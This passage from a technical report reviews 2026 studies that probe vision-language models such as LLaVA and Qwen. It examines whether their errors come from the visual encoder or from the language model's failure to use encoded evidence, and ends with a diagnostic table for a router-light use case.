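Based on the encoder probes, all three models should have listed the coordinates perfectly, but only one could. Probes on the language model's layers correctly identified that model. Three models are too few to rely on, but the result is a good reason to probe on both sides of the connector.

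In LLaVA-OneVision, the encoder's vectors enter the language model as part of its input, so the sharp drop suggests that the connector or the layers after it make positions harder to extract. A better connector might help. LLaMA-3.2's language model instead attends to the encoder's output at several layers, so a low probe score between those layers doesn't mean that the positions are lost.

When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates as text, LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision answered many more questions correctly, such as those about distances and averages. Much of their difficulty was therefore in extracting the positions from the image. But when the questions were about overall patterns, such as correlation, in plots of 16 to 128 points, the correct coordinates made the answers worse, so writing out what a probe can extract does not always help.

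Fine-tuning on up to 100,000 examples raised accuracy by 18.5 to 23.5 points, to between 78% and 86%. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors reflect fundamental limits of the architecture. They tried many training settings, but the errors could still come from the training method instead.

### When the probe finds only a weak signal

A gap between a model's answers and a probe's is more informative when the probe scores well. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about diagrams with five nodes joined by arrows. It correctly named the colour of the arrow between two nodes 80.6% of the time, where guessing gives 12.5%. But it was right only 53.9% of the time about an arrow's direction and 55.9% about whether a path of several arrows existed, where guessing gives 50% on both. Linear probes could decode both from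 the model's hidden states, so the researchers suggest that the model may have trouble using this information.

However, they counted any probe accuracy above guessing as decodable. In the vision encoder, probes for how two particular nodes are connected, such as an arrow's colour or direction or whether a path exists, stayed near that threshold, even though the reported figure was for the best patch in each layer, which inflates the score. If a probe guessed independently at 100 patches, its best accuracy on 200 diagrams would average about 59%. Inside the language model, probes on the words of the question did better for most properties, but for paths they were only slightly above guessing. Even perfect use of such a weak signal would often give wrong answers, so a better encoder might well help here.

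The probes' predictions were wrong in the opposite direction for the arrows' colours, which the probes could hardly extract from the encoder even though the model usually named them correctly. Yoshida and colleagues probed one patch at a time, while the language model can combine the patches that show the two nodes with those that show the arrow.

They also replaced the patch vectors on which the probes did well with an average vector. For most properties of single nodes and for the arrows' colours, this made the model's answers worse than replacing random patches did, so the model was using those vectors. The test was uninformative for direction and paths, where the model's answers were already close to guessing.

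Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and selected 83 cases in which this barely changed Qwen3-VL's output. Linear probes on the encoders of six models, used to detect the blur rather than the answer, could tell the blurred pictures from the clean ones with 72–79% accuracy. The models' preferred answer changed in only 2–11% of the same cases. Zhang takes the difference between the two figures, 66 to 71 percentage points, as evidence that the language model ignores what the encoder represents.

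The two figures aren't comparable, because a probe that guesses, paired with a model that never changes its answer, would already produce a difference of 0.5. A probe can also detect blur from the loss of fine detail without being able to identify the object. The unchanged answer may also be correct, since blurring an image doesn't change which object it shows. On a test that asks whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL had an error rate of only 10.5% in the fifth of cases where blurring affected it least. The experiment shows that the encoder encodes the alteration, but it is weak evidence that the encoder holds an answer the language model failed to use.

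### Missing evidence and unused evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) probed for the answer itself. They divide a model's errors into visual-representation failures, where the vectors lack the evidence for the correct answer, and visual-utilization failures, where the vectors contain that evidence but the model doesn't use it successfully.

The researchers asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, and gave them a list of possible answers. Their probe, VELens, checks for evidence of the correct answer, for example that a car is yellow:

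1. Take the vectors of the patches inside the car's outline or box, at every layer of the language model. The picture comes before the question in the input, so these vectors depend only on the picture.
2. Apply the matrix with which the model normally scores possible next words. This ranks the whole vocabulary for each patch.
3. Calculate what share of the other colours rank below "yellow". If yellow beats nine of the ten others, the score is 0.9.
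4. Average the scores over the patches, which gives one number per layer.
5. Give these numbers to a logistic regression that has learned from labelled objects whether the colour is really present.

A second probe checks whether the model has located the car, using the attention from the word "car" to the patches inside and outside the box. An error counts as a utilization failure if both probes are positive. On held-out data, the two probes together had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. VELens was somewhat better at detecting attributes than ordinary linear probes on LLaVA's vectors (0.91 to 0.97, compared with 0.83 to 0.94).

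The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. If these results are right, a better encoder could directly remove at most the remaining 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's.

#### Bounds for an imperfect probe

The probes can miss evidence or detect it where there is none, so Veikherman and colleagues calculated limits for *u*, the true share of errors that are utilization failures. They ran the same probes on two altered versions of each photograph, one with noise added to the object and one with its surroundings blurred to make the object stand out.

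Let *m* be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence, and *n* the same share after adding noise. The lower bound assumes that when evidence is truly missing, the probes report this at least as often as they do for the noisy pictures. Missing evidence accounts for a share 1 − u of the errors, so the probes must come up empty in at least n(1 − u) of all errors. Any evidence they overlook adds to that. Hence m ≥ n(1 − u), which gives

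u ≥ 1 − m / n

For the upper bound, let *d* be the share of errors in which the probes find evidence, and *e* the same share after emphasising the object. The assumption is that when evidence is truly there, the probes find it at least as often as they do in the emphasised pictures. Then d ≥ e × u, and so

u ≤ d / e

For LLaVA, emphasising the object raised detection from 86.5% (slightly higher than the overall estimate of 84.4%) to 88.8%. The upper bound is therefore 0.865 / 0.888, or about 97%, which rules out very little.

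The lower bound matters more. The probes found nothing in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, and the reported bound of 77.5% implies that they found nothing in about 69% of the noisy versions:

1 − 0.156 / 0.693 ≈ 0.775

Qwen's lower bound is 61.0%.

These lower bounds depend on an assumption about how often the probes detect evidence that isn't there. For LLaVA, the assumption is that this happens in at most 31% of the errors where there is no evidence. Noise may be a poor way to estimate this rate, because it also makes the object itself harder to recognise. In a real representation failure, the vectors may contain nothing about a surface but still show that the object is a table, which could be enough to move "wood" up the ranking. The probes would then be wrong more often than on noisy pictures.

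At least half of LLaVA's errors are utilization failures as long as the probes wrongly find evidence in no more than 69% of the cases where there is none. For Qwen the limit is 40%, so the conclusion is less secure than for LLaVA.

The bounds also don't account for differences in how words are used. To shorten the list of answers, the researchers merged detailed labels, counting "off white" and "silver" as grey, and "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" as triangular. The probes learned these conventions from the labels, but the prompt didn't explain them to the language model. If the model answers "white" for an off-white plate, that counts as an error, and the probes may well detect unused evidence for grey. LLaVA got 39.2% of these fairly simple questions wrong, so it would be worth checking how many of those errors come from the merged labels.

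#### Directing attention to the object

If the model encodes the evidence but doesn't use it, making it attend to the object should correct some answers. In every layer, the researchers multiplied the attention weights from the question's words to the patches inside the object's box by about 7.4, then rescaled all the weights to add up to one.

The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence, compared with 12% of the other errors. This supports the division into two kinds of error, because the probes predicted which errors would be easier to correct. The corrections among the other errors suggest that the probes had missed some evidence, or that some new answers were right by luck. At the strength used, the change also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong.

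The method needs someone to mark the object first. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reports a method that uses the model's own attention instead. The paper found that the deeper layers often attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong. Highlighting those regions with a mask improved accuracy in four model families without any training. Both results suggest that the reader is the part to improve, although attending to the right region evidently isn't always enough.

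### Averaging can hide which object has which colour

The way a probe combines the patches also affects whether evidence seems to be missing. A probe on the average of all patch vectors can fail even when the language model, which receives every vector, has all the information it needs.

Suppose a photograph shows an old router and a new one, each covered by one patch. The first coordinate of a patch's vector is 1 for the old router and −1 for the new one, and the second is 1 for a red light and −1 for a green light.

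| Photograph | Old router | New router | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old router red, new router green | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Old router green, new router red | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The two photographs have identical averages, so no probe, however powerful, can distinguish them using only the average. A reader that has both vectors can pick the one whose first coordinate is 1 and look up its colour, but the average has lost the binding, the information about which colour belongs to which router.

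Some encoders may preserve the binding in the average. If each vector had a third coordinate equal to the product of the other two, that coordinate would average 1 for the first photograph and −1 for the second, and a linear probe could distinguish them. A low score on averaged vectors may therefore be due more to the pooling than to the encoder, and an attention probe on the separate patches can help identify the cause.

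### Deciding what to change

Some errors occur because the model doesn't know a fact, even though it recognises what is in the picture. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require both, such as which country a pictured palace is in. They first checked whether the model could recognise the palace, by asking about its real name and three wrong ones. If it recognised the palace but gave the wrong country, they repeated the question with the name included. A correct answer then meant that the model knew the fact but hadn't recalled it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggested that it didn't know the fact, which a better encoder or more attention to the palace wouldn't fix.

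The evidence that language models fail to use information their encoders represent comes mostly from open models with around 4 to 14 billion weights, and from questions about colours, shapes and positions. Larger models may use more of this information, and encoders may capture less of what is needed from harder pictures. The company should therefore run the comparison on its own photographs and the model it plans to use, if it has access to the internal vectors.

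| Result for the router's light | What to try |
|---|---|
| Probes on the separate patches can't extract the colour from any layer of the encoder | A sharper or closer photograph, then a better encoder |
| Probes can extract the colour from the encoder but not after the connector | A better connector, or input from a different encoder layer |
| Probes can extract the colour inside the language model, but the answer is wrong | Fine-tuning the language model on questions about lights, or directing its attention to the light |
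| The model names the colour correctly but misjudges the fault | Explaining in the question what the colours mean |

The second row applies to models that take the encoder's vectors as part of their input. For a model like LLaMA-3.2, the company would instead have to probe the vectors that the language model looks up.

If the company needs only the colour of the light, it can use a reliable probe on the frozen encoder as its classifier instead of the language model.
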